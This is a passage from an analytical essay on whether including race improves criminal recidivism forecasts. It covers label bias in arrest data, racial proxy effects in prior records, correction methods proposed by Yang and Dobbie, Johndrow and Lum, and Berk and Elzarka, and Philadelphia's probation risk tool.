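All the accuracy figures so far come from comparing forecasts with arrests, charges or convictions. But a judge or probation officer wants to know whether someone will commit a crime, and an arrest depends on the police as well as the person. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, race can improve predictions of arrest without improving predictions of crime.

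Take two groups of 1,000 people who leave custody, and suppose that 40% of each group commit a crime within two years. The police catch 50% of the offenders in group A but only 35% of those in group B, and they never arrest an innocent person. The arrest rates are therefore 20% and 14%. A race-blind model fitted to these arrests gives everyone a probability of 17%, while a race-aware model gives 20% to group A and 14% to group B. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

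| Outcome | Race-blind | Race-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 0.1411 | 0.1402 |
| Crime | 0.2929 | 0.2938 |

Including race improves the forecasts of arrest by 0.0009 and worsens the forecasts of crime by the same amount. A researcher who has only arrest records can calculate only the first row, and would conclude that including race helps. The apparent gain is larger than the gain from including race for men in Georgia.

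Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call this problem "label bias" and prove a theorem about when leaving out a predictor improves forecasts of the true outcome. For two groups of equal size, the theorem implies that adding race changes the Brier score for crime by (*g*² − 2*gh*)/4, where *g* is the gap between the groups' arrest rates and *h* is the gap between their rates of offending. Adding race therefore helps only if *h* is more than half of *g*. In the example, *g* is six points and *h* is zero. If the arrest gap were still six points but group A offended more by four points, using race would improve the forecasts of crime even though the arrests exaggerate the difference. Whether race improves forecasts of crime therefore depends on how large the bias in arrests is compared with any real difference in offending.

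### Homicide as a well-recorded crime

One reply is to predict a crime that is hard to hide. Berk and colleagues write that homicides and attempted homicides are "detected and reported with greater accuracy" than most other crimes. In a crowded city, someone usually calls the police about a body or gunshots, and the police take such calls seriously. Berk and colleagues also trust the charges, because Pennsylvania has the death penalty and prosecutors want strong evidence before they charge anyone with killing. Police have much less discretion over a killing than over marijuana smoking, which an officer can ignore on one street and make an arrest for a mile away.

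However, the police can know that a killing happened without knowing who did it, and most of Philadelphia's murders appeared to go without an arrest. In England and Wales, by contrast, the police usually solve over 90% of murders. The outcome also includes attempted homicide, which leaves less evidence when a shot misses.

Charges could misrepresent racial differences in killing if the police solve killings by Black and white people at different rates. If they solve 45% of both, charges understate both groups' rates of killing in the same proportion, and the group with the higher charge rate still has the higher rate of killing. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The police made an arrest in 73% of murders by white offenders and 67% of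 murders by Black offenders. This small gap is evidence against the idea that the police catch Black killers more often.

These figures leave out incidents in which nobody recorded the offender's race, which is hard to determine when the killer is unidentified. When Fogliato and colleagues counted all the murders in their 16 states, the arrest rate fell to 58%. Least is therefore known about the cases that would settle the matter. The earlier research that Fogliato and colleagues cite found lower arrest rates for homicide in mainly Black neighborhoods. If that holds in Philadelphia, charges there may understate the association between race and killing.

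### Drug arrests

Drug crime is the standard example of biased measurement. Buyers and sellers rarely call the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers look. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, report that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. That is nearly three times as many arrests per user among Black people as among everyone else. They also report that Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana, but that police arrest Black people for possession at about twice the rate.

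A count of users is a rough measure of drug crime, because the police also arrest people for selling, and some users buy far more often than others. But selling does not seem to explain the gap. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe research in Seattle that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because the police concentrated their resources in certain areas, they arrested a larger share of the Black people who delivered drugs than of the white people who did. The civil-rights lawyer David Rudovsky gave Popp the same explanation ("that's where the cops are") for the many drug arrests of Black youths.

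Race may therefore help predict drug arrests mainly because it helps predict where the police are. Drug enforcement is less likely to explain all the small gains in earlier tests, since Zeng and colleagues found that race improved predictions of arrest for general violence about as much as for drug offenses.

### Violent crime

Victims of violence usually see the offender, so researchers can compare arrests with what victims report. In the United States, the racial mix of violent offenders reported in the national victim survey roughly matches that of people arrested for violence. Police also have less discretion over arrests for violence than for minor crimes. For these reasons, many researchers consider violent arrests the least biased measure of offending available.

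Police records contain only the crimes that someone reported, about half of all violent offenses. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, corrected for this with the victim survey, which asks people whether the police knew about each crime. They estimated how likely victims were to report each kind of incident and weighted the police records accordingly. If victims report half of all incidents of some kind, each one in the police records counts as two. The table gives the percentage of incidents that led to an arrest, from the 2021 study for crimes known to the police and from the 2023 study for all crimes:

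| Offense | Known crimes: white offenders | Known crimes: Black offenders | All crimes: white offenders | All crimes: Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36 | 19 | 17 | 9 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 | 34 | 25 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 | 22 | 18 |
| Rape (all sex offenses in the 2023 study) | 27 | 25 | 5 | 5 |

Neither study found that police were more likely to arrest Black offenders than white offenders for any of these crimes. Across all four types, 21% of crimes by white offenders and 17% of crimes by Black offenders led to an arrest, although the standard errors of seven and five points are larger than the gap. After Fogliato and colleagues controlled for injuries, weapons, location and the relationship between victim and offender, the difference almost disappeared for assaults and sex offenses. For robbery, the odds of arrest were still 23% higher for white offenders.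 If these estimates are right, bias in who gets arrested is a poor explanation for any value race has in predicting violent arrests, and robbery arrests may understate the racial difference in offending.

Much of the gap in the 2021 study comes from differences between cities. The police made an arrest in 26% of simple assault cases in Memphis, where 89% of offenders were Black, and in 54% of cases in the Nashville area, where 57% were Black. Within each area, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But about half of Tennessee's recorded simple assaults by Black offenders took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those by white offenders, which produces a large gap statewide. Detroit has a similar effect on Michigan's figures. A statewide tool for Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk of violence among people from Memphis, and race would partly stand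 in for the city. A tool for a single city, such as Philadelphia's, avoids this problem, though arrest rates may still differ between neighborhoods.

Whether white or Black offenders are more likely to be arrested also depends on which crimes researchers examine. Fogliato and colleagues found in 2021 that white offenders' higher chance of arrest appeared mostly when the victim was white, and weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. The 2023 study found the opposite for assaults, even though it used police records from nearly the same years. Both studies show that their regressions do not fully capture how race relates to arrest, so a single adjusted figure for "the effect of race" means little.

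Studies using other methods have reached different conclusions. Lantz and Wenger compared Black and white people who took part in the same violent crime, so the victim, place and police force were the same for both. According to the 2021 study, they found that Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite what appears to be the same research for an estimate that the police are more than twice as likely to arrest Black people for an offense. They also cite a meta-analysis of police decisions in which Black suspects were consistently more likely to be arrested than white suspects. But the 2023 study describes surveys in which prisoners and serious juvenile offenders reported their own crimes, and these showed no racial disparity in arrests.

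Cofone and Khern-am-nuai go further than most critics and dispute that violent offending differs by race at all. They cite research that finds no difference after controlling for economic conditions, neighborhood crime and policing. But such controls mainly explain why groups differ. Race can improve a forecast if people of different races with the same recorded facts offend at different rates, and risk assessment tools seldom record neighborhood conditions.

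Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also estimate that in ProPublica's Broward County data, the recidivism rates of otherwise similar Black and white defendants differ by 12 to 19 percentage points, and they treat this gap as bias. It could instead reflect a difference in offending, or differences between the defendants that the data do not record. To support their reading, they cite another study that found a gap of about 11% in how often courts hold Black and white defendants before trial, though they say the similarity between the two gaps is not conclusive. Courts decide who is held before trial, so the gap in detention is weak evidence of whom the police arrest later.

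### Errors in the prior record

Policing can distort the predictors as well as the outcome, because the most useful predictors are often police records. Suppose that police arrest people from group A for 50% of their crimes and people from group B for 35%. If one person from each group has seven prior arrests, the person from group A has committed about 14 crimes and the person from group B about 20. If each keeps offending at their previous rate and policing doesn't change, each can expect seven more arrests over the same length of time. Race then adds nothing to a forecast of arrests based on prior arrests, although the person from group B will commit over 40% more crimes.

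A score based on prior arrests would therefore pass the test that Skeem and Lowenkamp used but overstate how much crime members of group A commit relative to group B. When race adds no predictive value, that may be because it is irrelevant to both arrest and crime, or because the same bias affects the predictors and the outcome.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that including race can correct for bias in the predictors if the outcome data are unbiased. With an accurate record of later crimes, a race-aware model would learn that the same number of arrests means less crime in one group than in another, and it would lower the first group's forecasts. If later arrests have the same bias as earlier ones, the model cannot learn this.

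Race can also predict arrest in one direction and crime in the other. Return to the two groups of 1,000, and suppose that the same 400 people in each group also committed a crime in an earlier period, when the police had the same chances of catching them. The table shows the people who were not caught in that earlier period:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with no earlier arrest | 800 | 860 |
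| Share who now commit a crime | 25% | 30% |
| Share whom the police now arrest | 12.5% | 10.6% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence in group A, because the police would probably have caught a larger share of its offenders. Group A members with clean records are therefore less likely to commit a crime than others with clean records, but more likely to be arrested. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend leaving out any predictor that, given the other predictors, is associated with more arrests but less crime, or the reverse.

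They illustrate the problem with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. The predictor they tested was whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area, rather than race. They had no record of actual crimes, so they simulated crimes under different assumptions. The model without the area predicted the simulated crimes better whenever they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. Arrest data alone cannot show whether that assumption is true.

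Berk acknowledged to Popp that arrests and convictions are both imperfect predictors, but said he could test which worked better, and that "arrests predict better". This is a good reason to use arrests to predict further arrests or charges. It doesn't show that arrests measure past crime better than convictions do, because persistent policing patterns would also make old arrests good predictors of new ones.

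Some studies find that Black people have fewer rearrests than others once prior record is taken into account. *The Association of Traumatic Brain Injury, post-traumatic stress disorder, and criminal recidivism* (Lattimore, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) followed 564 people for an average of 692 days after their release from prison in South Carolina. It controlled for brain injury, post-traumatic stress disorder, age, sex, drug use, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests. African Americans had about 24% fewer new arrests of any kind than the other former prisoners, almost all of whom were white. They had 27% more violent arrests, but that difference was not statistically significant. The time to the first new arrest did not differ significantly by race either, so the result depends on whether one counts arrests or measures how soon they happen. Both differences in arrest counts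 are in the same direction as those for Black men in the review of PATTERN.

Heavier past policing could produce such a result by inflating Black people's prior records, but only if the difference in policing later shrank, because otherwise it would inflate their new arrests as well. National figures give little support to that explanation. *Racial Disparity in Arrests Increased as Crime Rates Declined* (Redbird and Albrecht, 2020) estimates that where the average Black American lived, the Black arrest rate rose from 1.4 times the white rate in 1999 to 1.8 times in 2015. However, Redbird and Albrecht cannot observe crime directly, and South Carolina may have differed from the country as a whole.

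### How much bias would change the answer?

Because nobody can observe every crime, Fogliato and colleagues asked in 2020 how much hidden reoffending it would take to change conclusions about race. For simplicity, they assumed that the Broward County records include all reoffending by Black defendants but miss some by white defendants. The two groups' rates would then be equal if 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without it being recorded. Those defendants would make up nearly a quarter of all white reoffenders. Even if the rates were equal, ProPublica's criticism of COMPAS would still hold, because under most assumptions about who the hidden reoffenders were, the gaps in error rates would be wider than those in the records.

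Much less bias could explain the smaller gaps in other studies. In the PCRA's low-risk category (12% against 10%), both groups could have reoffended equally often if the police were only 20% more likely to catch the Black reoffenders. For men in Georgia, whose first-year arrest rates were 31.7% and 30.2%, a 5% difference in the chance of arrest would be enough. If the police catch about one offender in five, that is only one percentage point. The 2023 study of violent crime had standard errors of five to seven points, far too large to detect such a difference.

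## When race is left out, do other predictors take its place?

In most of the tests so far, adding race to a model that already had other predictors improved its forecasts only slightly. A common explanation is that the other predictors already contain the same information, but this can be true in two different ways. In the first version of the invented population, race added nothing to a model that already used the number of priors, even though priors were not a proxy for race.

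Now suppose the police rearrest people in group A more often than people in group B with the same record. A race-blind model cannot adjust for this directly. But because long records are more common in group A, the model captures a little of the difference by giving long records more weight than it would if it included race. This extra weight is the proxy effect, the part of a predictor's weight that it gets by standing in for race.

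### Can the other facts identify a person's race?

The more accurately other predictors can predict race, the better they can stand in for it. Zeng and colleagues used records of prisoners released in 1994 to test whether the 48 predictors in their arrest forecasts could also predict if a prisoner was white, Black or Hispanic. The predictions were much better than guessing. The researchers expected this because Black prisoners tend to have longer criminal histories than white prisoners. But the predictions were "far from perfect" with every method, so the 48 predictors did not contain all the information about race.

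Those facts covered age, sex, drug and alcohol abuse, time served and criminal history, but not where a person lived. A tool that used zip codes, as Philadelphia's first one did, could probably identify race more accurately.

Even a short list of predictors can contain some information about race. In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) tested whether six predictors from the Broward County records were associated with race: age, sex, number of adult priors and three counts of juvenile charges. All six were, and the evidence was strongest for adult priors and age.

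The combination of facts that best predicts race may have little weight in a forecast of arrest, so none of this proves that a recidivism model works by identifying race. How much race matters to the forecast depends on the size of the proxy effect, which can be calculated with a little algebra.

### How much weight moves to prior record

Let *b* be the amount that having many priors adds to a person's probability of rearrest, and let *g* be the amount that belonging to group A adds. If *a* is the probability for someone in group B with few priors, then anyone's probability is

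*a* + *b* × (many priors) + *g* × (group A)

where each item in brackets is 1 if it applies to the person and 0 if it doesn't. A race-blind model gives everyone with many priors the same forecast, their average rate of rearrest, and does likewise for everyone with few. Of the 450 people with many priors, 300 belong to group A, so their average is *a* + *b* + *g* × 300/450. Of the 550 with few priors, 200 belong to group A, so their average is *a* + *g* × 200/550. The weight on priors is the difference between these averages:

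*b* + *g* × (300/450 − 200/550) = *b* + *g* × *d*

Here *d*, the difference in racial make-up between people with many priors and people with few, is 0.303. If *b* is 0.20 and *g* is 0.10, leaving out race raises the weight on priors from 0.200 to 0.230.

If *a* is 0.30, the race-blind forecasts are 56.7% for people with many priors and 33.6% for people with few. With the original weight of 0.20 and the same overall rate of rearrest, they would be 55% and 35%. The proxy effect adds 1.7 points to the forecast of everyone with many priors, including the 150 in group B. Group A fares worse on average because 60% of its members have many priors, compared with 30% of group B. The gap between the groups' average forecasts grows from 6.0 to 6.9 points.

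Priors are a weak substitute for race in this population. Belonging to group A adds ten points to a person's risk, and the race-blind model recovers only 0.9 points of that difference. In a linear model, the fraction recovered equals the squared correlation between race and priors, which is 0.09 here. With several predictors, the fraction equals the share of the variation in race that they jointly account for.

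Yang and Dobbie derive the proxy effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias, from regression equations and give an example in which it is much larger. They imagine 50 Black and 50 white defendants, where 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a model that includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted probability of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, a record adds 70.7 points, and the average forecast is 35 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Correcting the weight on a record to 54.1 points reduces that gap to 27 points.

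A proxy effect occurs only if race helps predict the outcome and correlates with a predictor in the model. Neither race nor a criminal record has to cause anything, because the formula only describes how the weights in one regression relate to those in another.

The proxy effect can also favor the group with longer records. If *g* is −0.05 instead of 0.10, leaving out race lowers the weight on priors from 0.200 to 0.185. Something similar may happen in the federal prison system, where Black men had lower rates of general recidivism than white men with the same PATTERN score. Correcting for the proxy effect there could increase the weight on criminal history and widen the racial gap in scores.

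The same algebra helps explain why race adds so little accuracy. Leaving it out worsens the Brier score by *g*² times the variation in race that the other predictors do not account for. In the invented population this is 0.1² × 0.25 × 0.91, or 0.0023. The loss is small if the other predictors identify race almost perfectly or if *g* is close to zero. In the data of Zeng and colleagues, the other predictors were far from identifying race perfectly, so a small *g* is probably the main reason race added little. Among prisoners with the same recorded facts, race made little difference to the chance of a new arrest, at least on average across the 15 states. The proxy effects in their models were probably small too, since they are proportional to *g*.

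But Yang and Dobbie report substantial proxy effects in New York City's pretrial system, where they tested nearly all the commonly used types of algorithm. Tools in common use often have far fewer than 48 predictors, which can leave more for race to explain. Even a small proxy effect can move many people across a cut-off for detention.

### Correcting the weights

The crudest remedy is to drop every predictor that correlates with race. When Petersilia and Turner did this, they lost much of their small gain over chance. Yang and Dobbie add that it may be impossible in criminal justice, where nearly every available fact correlates with race. They find that the makers of existing tools follow no clear principle in deciding which predictors to drop. Virginia's sentencing commission removed employment and marital status from its tool in 2012, and the designers of the Salient Factor Score eventually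 dropped employment and education, but both tools kept criminal history. Yang and Dobbie argue that this satisfies nobody, because dropping employment discards information that predicts recidivism among people of the same race, and keeping criminal history leaves its proxy effect in place.

Gottfredson and Jarjoura pointed out in 1996 that a model that ignores race is misspecified. It omits a variable that belongs in the equation, so the weights on the remaining variables are wrong. They found that the scores from a prediction device behind a working set of guidelines correlated with race and gender. They also showed that one can estimate unbiased models "with little appreciable loss of predictive utility". However, correct weights do not make a score independent of race. If the score counts priors, a group with more of them will still have higher scores on average.

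Yang and Dobbie propose two ways to keep the correlates without their proxy effects. In the first, which they adapt from the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor, an analyst fits the model with race included, so that the weight on priors doesn't include a proxy effect for race. The agency then scores everyone using the population average for race instead of their own race. In the invented population, half the people belong to group A, so everyone gets half of *g*. The forecast is 55% for people with many priors and 35% for people with few, whatever their group.

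The correction reduces accuracy only slightly here, raising the Brier score from 0.2333 for the ordinary race-blind model to 0.2335. In Yang and Dobbie's example, where race has a larger effect and correlates more strongly with criminal record, the score would rise from 0.126 to 0.133. In general, the increase grows with *g*² and with the share of the variation in race that the other predictors account for, so it is largest where the proxy effect is largest.

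While developing a tool for judges, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found that race and county were significant predictors of recidivism. It left both out of the scale but controlled for them when estimating the weights of the other factors, so that those weights would not include the effects of race and county.

Yang and Dobbie's second method fits the model to white people only and then applies it to everyone. In a sample with only one race, a criminal record cannot stand in for race. The two methods give the same weights if a record has the same effect in both groups, but it may not. In their example, a record raises the chance of missing court by 67 points among white defendants and by about 38 among Black defendants. The first method uses a compromise of 54 points for everyone, and the second uses 67. The gap between the average forecasts for Black and white defendants is therefore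 27 points with the first method and 33 with the second. The second figure is close to the 35 points of the ordinary race-blind model.

Still, algorithms using either method would detain substantially fewer Black defendants in New York than the commonly used algorithms would. Neither method can correct for the effect of unequal policing on criminal records, because both count every prior in full.

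### Removing race from the predictors

Johndrow and Lum change the predictors instead of the weights. They want forecasts to have the same distribution in every racial group, so they alter the data until none of the predictors, alone or in combination, contains information about race. They applied the method to Broward County in these steps:

1. Find each defendant's rank by age within their own racial group, and replace their age with the age at the same rank among all defendants. Someone older than 70% of their own group gets the age that is higher than 70% of everyone's.
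2. Do the same for adult priors, but rank defendants among people of the same race and the same adjusted age.
3. Continue through the three juvenile counts and sex, each time taking account of race and of all the predictors already adjusted.
4. Fit a random forest to the adjusted data to predict rearrest within two years.

Each step takes account of the predictors already adjusted, because adjusting each predictor separately can leave information about race in their combinations. Many defendants tie on a predictor, for example because they have no juvenile charges, and the method ranks tied defendants at random. Johndrow and Lum therefore made 50 versions of the adjusted data and averaged the results.

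After the adjustment, the distributions of forecasts for the racial groups were nearly identical, and the AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. Northpointe had reported 0.70 for COMPAS on the same data. But the pooled AUC does not reflect larger changes within the groups. At a 50% cut-off, the results were as follows:

| | African American | Caucasian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, before | 24% | 13% | 12% |
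| False positive rate, after | 18% | 22% | 19% |
| Rearrested among those flagged, before | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Rearrested among those flagged, after | 75% | 63% | 65% |

The false positive rates became more equal, mainly because the forest now flagged more white and Hispanic defendants who were not rearrested. But the gap between the rearrest rates of flagged African American and flagged white defendants grew from four points to 12, with the African American rate higher in both cases. Someone who knew both the forecast and the defendant's race could therefore predict rearrest better than someone who knew only the forecast.

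Johndrow and Lum would not count this as a fault, because they do not trust rearrest as a measure of reoffending. They argue that nobody can tell how biased it is, so the reasonable default is to treat all races as having the same distribution of risk. But they have to assume that rearrest is an unbiased measure of reoffending among people of the same race. If that assumption failed, their method could also adjust for other characteristics, but an analyst would have to know which ones.

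The method also requires the agency to know each person's race when scoring them, since a defendant's rank depends on the racial group the agency compares them with. Two people of different races with the same age and record can therefore get different forecasts. This never happens with Yang and Dobbie's methods, which apply the same formula to everyone.

### Training an algorithm on white offenders

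In *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, Richard Berk and Ayya Elzarka used real cases to test an algorithm trained only on white people. They wanted a tool that enough of the interested parties would accept, and did not claim it would be perfectly fair. Their data covered 300,000 people arraigned in a large metropolitan area between 2007 and mid-2015. Of these, 67% were Black and 32% were white. The algorithm, a form of boosting, forecast one of three outcomes after release: no arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime, or an arrest for a violent one.

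Berk and Elzarka had already left out race, gender, juvenile arrests and arrests for minor offenses such as loitering, over which police have wide discretion. They first trained the algorithm on everyone and then on white people only. Because training on white people left a racial gap in the forecasts, they tried two further adjustments. The table compares the percentages of people for whom each version forecast a violent arrest with the percentages who had one, calculated from the counts that they report for their test data:

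| Training | Forecast: white | Forecast: Black | Actual: white | Actual: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.1 | 12.0 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| White people only | 9.5 | 15.7 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| White people only, with Black people's prior counts reduced to their square roots | 9.5 | 20.9 | 7.3 | 11.0 |
| White people only, with violent arrests given less weight in training | 2.6 | 5.1 | 7.1 | 11.2 |

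Forecasts for white and Black people were equal in the first row, but six points apart with white-only training. Berk and Elzarka take the equal forecasts as evidence that racial bias in risk assessment is not inevitable. But the actual rates in the first row are hard to explain. In the whole dataset, 7% of white people and 11% of Black people had a violent arrest, and a random half of such a large dataset should have almost the same rates. Instead, both groups in that row have about the rate for all races together, 10%, as one would expect if something had gone wrong in matching people's race to their records. If so, the first row cannot show how ordinary training treats the two groups, or whether white-only training widened the gap.

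The second row does not have this problem, and it may help explain why race adds so little. The algorithm had no information about race, and its training data included no outcomes from Black people's cases. It forecast violent arrests too often for both groups, but its forecast rate was 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, which is close to the ratio between the actual rates. Differences in age, current charges and prior record may therefore account for most of the racial gap in violent arrests in this city.

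Berk and Elzarka then considered the objection that policing inflates Black people's records. They replaced each count of prior arrests for Black people with its square root, so that 16 arrests became four, and ran the altered records through the algorithm trained on white people. To their surprise, forecasts of violence for Black people rose to 20.9%. Halving the counts had much the same effect. They suggest that bias in prior records may not be the source of the unfairness, though they call these tests "hardly definitive".

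That caution is justified, because they altered the records without retraining the algorithm. It had learned from records in which the number of priors, the age at first charge and the current charges were related in the usual way, and the alterations may have changed those relationships. They themselves attribute the result to the square roots. Johndrow and Lum avoid the problem by fitting the model to the adjusted data.

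The final adjustment gave less weight to violent arrests among the white people in the training data. Forecasts of violence became rare for everyone, and the racial gap fell from about six percentage points to less than three. But the ratio between the groups, which Berk and Elzarka suggest using to compare such small percentages, rose from 1.6 to 2.0. The algorithm also flagged far fewer of the people who went on to have a violent arrest. The share flagged fell from 28% to 9% among Black people and from 23% to 9% among white people.

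### Should a real difference in risk be removed too?

Most of the disagreement over these remedies is about what they should remove. To help distinguish the possibilities, the table applies each method to the version of the invented population in which belonging to group A adds ten points to a person's risk. In the fourth row, group B stands in for white people.

| Method | Group A: many priors, few priors | Group B: many priors, few priors | Gap between group averages | Brier score |
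|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use race | 60%, 40% | 50%, 30% | 16.0 points | 0.2310 |
| Leave race out | 56.7%, 33.6% | 56.7%, 33.6% | 6.9 points | 0.2333 |
| Fit with race, score everyone at the average | 55%, 35% | 55%, 35% | 6.0 points | 0.2335 |
| Fit on group B only | 50%, 30% | 50%, 30% | 6.0 points | 0.2360 |
| Remove race from the predictors | 48.2%, 37.7% | 51.7%, 40.7% | 0 points | 0.2394 |

For comparison, predicting the overall rate of 44% for everyone would score 0.2464. Correcting the proxy effect barely worsens the score, but removing racial information from the predictors loses nearly half of the race-blind model's improvement over that forecast. The loss is unusually large because priors here have only two values, so the method has to move many people between "many" and "few" at random. With finer data, as in Broward County, the loss is much smaller.

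Every method except the first leaves out the ten-point difference between people with the same record. If that difference comes from policing, leaving it out is right. If people in group A commit more crimes than people in group B with the same record, the forecasts are too low for group A relative to group B. Fitting the model to group B alone then makes every forecast for group A ten points too low.

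When Virginia's sentencing commission built its tool in the 1990s, it found, according to Yang and Dobbie, that race was highly predictive of recidivism. But it judged that race was "standing in" for things it could not measure well, such as poverty, poor schools and a lack of jobs, so it left race out and accepted some loss of accuracy. On this view, the difference in risk may be real, but a tool should not raise a person's score because of their race. The same reasoning supports removing the proxy effect, which adds a small part of that difference to the score of everyone with a long record.

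The six-point gap that remains after this correction exists because more people in group A have many priors, and priors predict rearrest *within* each group. Yang and Dobbie treat this gap as legitimate, at least for the purpose of their method, and remove only the part of a predictor's weight that depends on race. Johndrow and Lum remove the whole gap because they regard both the records and the rearrests as products of unequal policing. In the table, their method gives someone with many priors a 48.2% forecast chance of rearrest in group A and 51.7% in group B, although police rearrest people with that record more often in group A.

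Berk and Elzarka raise the possibility that forecasts should reflect base rates that truly differ between groups. They also raise the objection that their own adjustments, by giving less weight to prior crimes or new arrests, give less weight to the people those crimes harm, who often live in the same disadvantaged neighborhoods as the offenders. The city they studied had 351 homicides in 2018, and 92% of the victims were African American.

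How persuasive each side is depends partly on the crime. Assuming equal risk across racial groups is reasonable for drug offenses, where arrests are a poor guide to who offends, but harder to defend for violent offenses. Johndrow and Lum's outcome, rearrest for any crime, includes both.

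## What do the findings imply for excluding race?

The researchers who built a homicide forecast for Philadelphia's probation and parole department included race, and they estimated that removing it would increase forecasting error by 2%. Knowing this, the department still chose to leave race out of the tool it began using in 2009.

Explaining the decision to Popp, Charles Hoyt, the department's director, accepted that race and other demographic facts made "additional statistical contributions" to the forecasts. But the department had found that it could predict accurately enough with the criminal-justice data that officials already used at other stages of a case. His explanation combines a finding that a tool without race still predicted well with a judgment about how much accuracy the department needed.

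### What Philadelphia left out, and when

Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, list the predictors in the first three versions of the working tool, all of them random forests:

| Version | In use | Number of predictors | Facts about the person's home area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | March 2009 to April 2010 | 34 | Population, average household income, average house value, household size and distance from the city |
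| Model B | April 2010 to November 2011 | 48 | The same |
| Model C | From November 2011 | 12 | The zip code itself |

None of the three used a person's race, or the number or share of Black residents in the person's zip code, which the research version had used. Popp writes that the working tool also removed explicit data on wealth, but Models A and B used the average income and house value in each zip code.

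Model C replaced these averages with the zip code because the census figures dated from 2000 and were becoming outdated. Its designers wanted the zip code to represent everything about an area, which could include its racial makeup. Zip code was one of the strongest predictors, and only the number of earlier stays in the county's jails clearly mattered more to the model's overall accuracy. In one West Philadelphia zip code, the model rated more than a quarter of new cases as high risk, although the department had planned for about 15% across the city.

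The department removed zip codes in May 2016, according to a correction to Popp's article. Popp does not give the reason or the effect on accuracy. The 2% figure for race does not measure that effect, because the researchers calculated it with zip codes still in the model.

The department also considered more than accuracy when choosing other predictors. Its leaders insisted on including age at first juvenile offense, the number of serious charges in the current case and earlier charges for sexual offenses. These three added little to the forecasts, but the leaders thought they needed them to defend the tool to others in the justice system. The designers left out employment and foster-care records, which might have improved the forecasts, because the software could not retrieve them instantly when someone arrived at intake.

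### How many crimes would exclusion allow?

In 2009 Berk and colleagues wrote that "an informed democracy" might choose to leave out race, accepting slightly more error to make the whole process more legitimate. They did not recommend this for Philadelphia, but they stressed that their method did not depend on race. Later comparisons in other places also found that the loss of accuracy is small. But Berk and colleagues did not measure the gain in legitimacy, and accuracy figures cannot show whether that gain is worth the loss.

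Another argument for excluding race does not rely on legitimacy. In *Risk assessment tools in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry*, Douglas, Pugh and colleagues (2017) suggest that racial profiling is most objectionable when it is unnecessary because more specific predictors are available and race adds nothing to them. By that standard, a near-zero gain in accuracy is itself a reason to leave race out. They also warn against removing contentious predictors before anyone has tested what they add. Researchers have now tested what race adds on several datasets.

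Richard Berk put the opposing case to Popp in 2017. Asked whether it was fair to take away someone's liberty because of a bad address, he replied, "How many more homicides are you prepared to tolerate", and offered a hundred, fifty or twenty-five as possible answers. He was talking about neighborhood, not race, but the same question applies to any predictor that improves a forecast, and anyone who wants to exclude one should be willing to say how much additional harm they would accept.

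On the natural reading of the 2% figure, the Philadelphia forest would have missed about 13 more of the 667 people charged with homicide or attempted homicide in the two samples if it had lost the information on race. These people began supervision over two and a half years, so it would have missed about five more a year, and probably fewer if the researchers had refitted the model without race.

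But a correct forecast saves a life only if the department then does something that works. If closer supervision prevented one in ten of these crimes, missing five people a year would mean one more homicide or attempted homicide every two years. If it prevented none, leaving out race would not lead to any more deaths.

In 2009 Berk and colleagues did not know whether intervention would work. Some of the people they identified had committed new crimes before the department could offer them any meaningful help. In a 2007 experiment, the department randomly assigned about 1,600 people forecast to be low-risk to either the usual monthly meetings or one meeting every six months. Popp reports no meaningful difference in reoffending over the next year. The result may not apply to high-risk people, but it shows that more supervision does not always reduce crime.

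Berk's question also applies to choices unrelated to race. When the department tried treating a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the tool put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise, so the department settled on a ratio of about 2.5 to one. Model C, which forecast serious crimes such as murder, robbery and aggravated assault, missed 4,468 cases in the data used to build it and wrongly flagged 11,700. A higher ratio would have reduced the misses but required more officers. If a limited budget can justify missing some future offenders, a principle against judging people by race might justify it too.

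Whether a small gain in accuracy justifies using race might also depend on how and where the forecast is used. Barnes and Hyatt ask whether race might be acceptable in a tool that controls admission to treatment or sets the level of supervision, but not in one used for sentencing. Douglas and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm where conditions of detention are worse.

### What exclusion changes

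Some critics think that leaving out race achieves little because its correlates remain. The first part of Mayson's *Bias In, Bias Out* is titled "The Impossibility of Race Neutrality". Douglas and colleagues point out that a tool that ignores ethnicity may still give one ethnic group higher scores on average. This may be a problem if the scores exaggerate the group's risk. It may be a problem even if they don't, because past injustice may have caused the difference in risk or because the scores may stigmatize the group.

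It may also seem that if race adds almost no accuracy to a tool, leaving it out cannot change the scores much. But the loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how much the scores change. The loss grows with the *square* of the difference in risk between people of different races with the same record, while the change in the gap between average scores grows only in proportion to that difference. The table shows this for the invented population from the previous section, using different values for the extra risk in group A:

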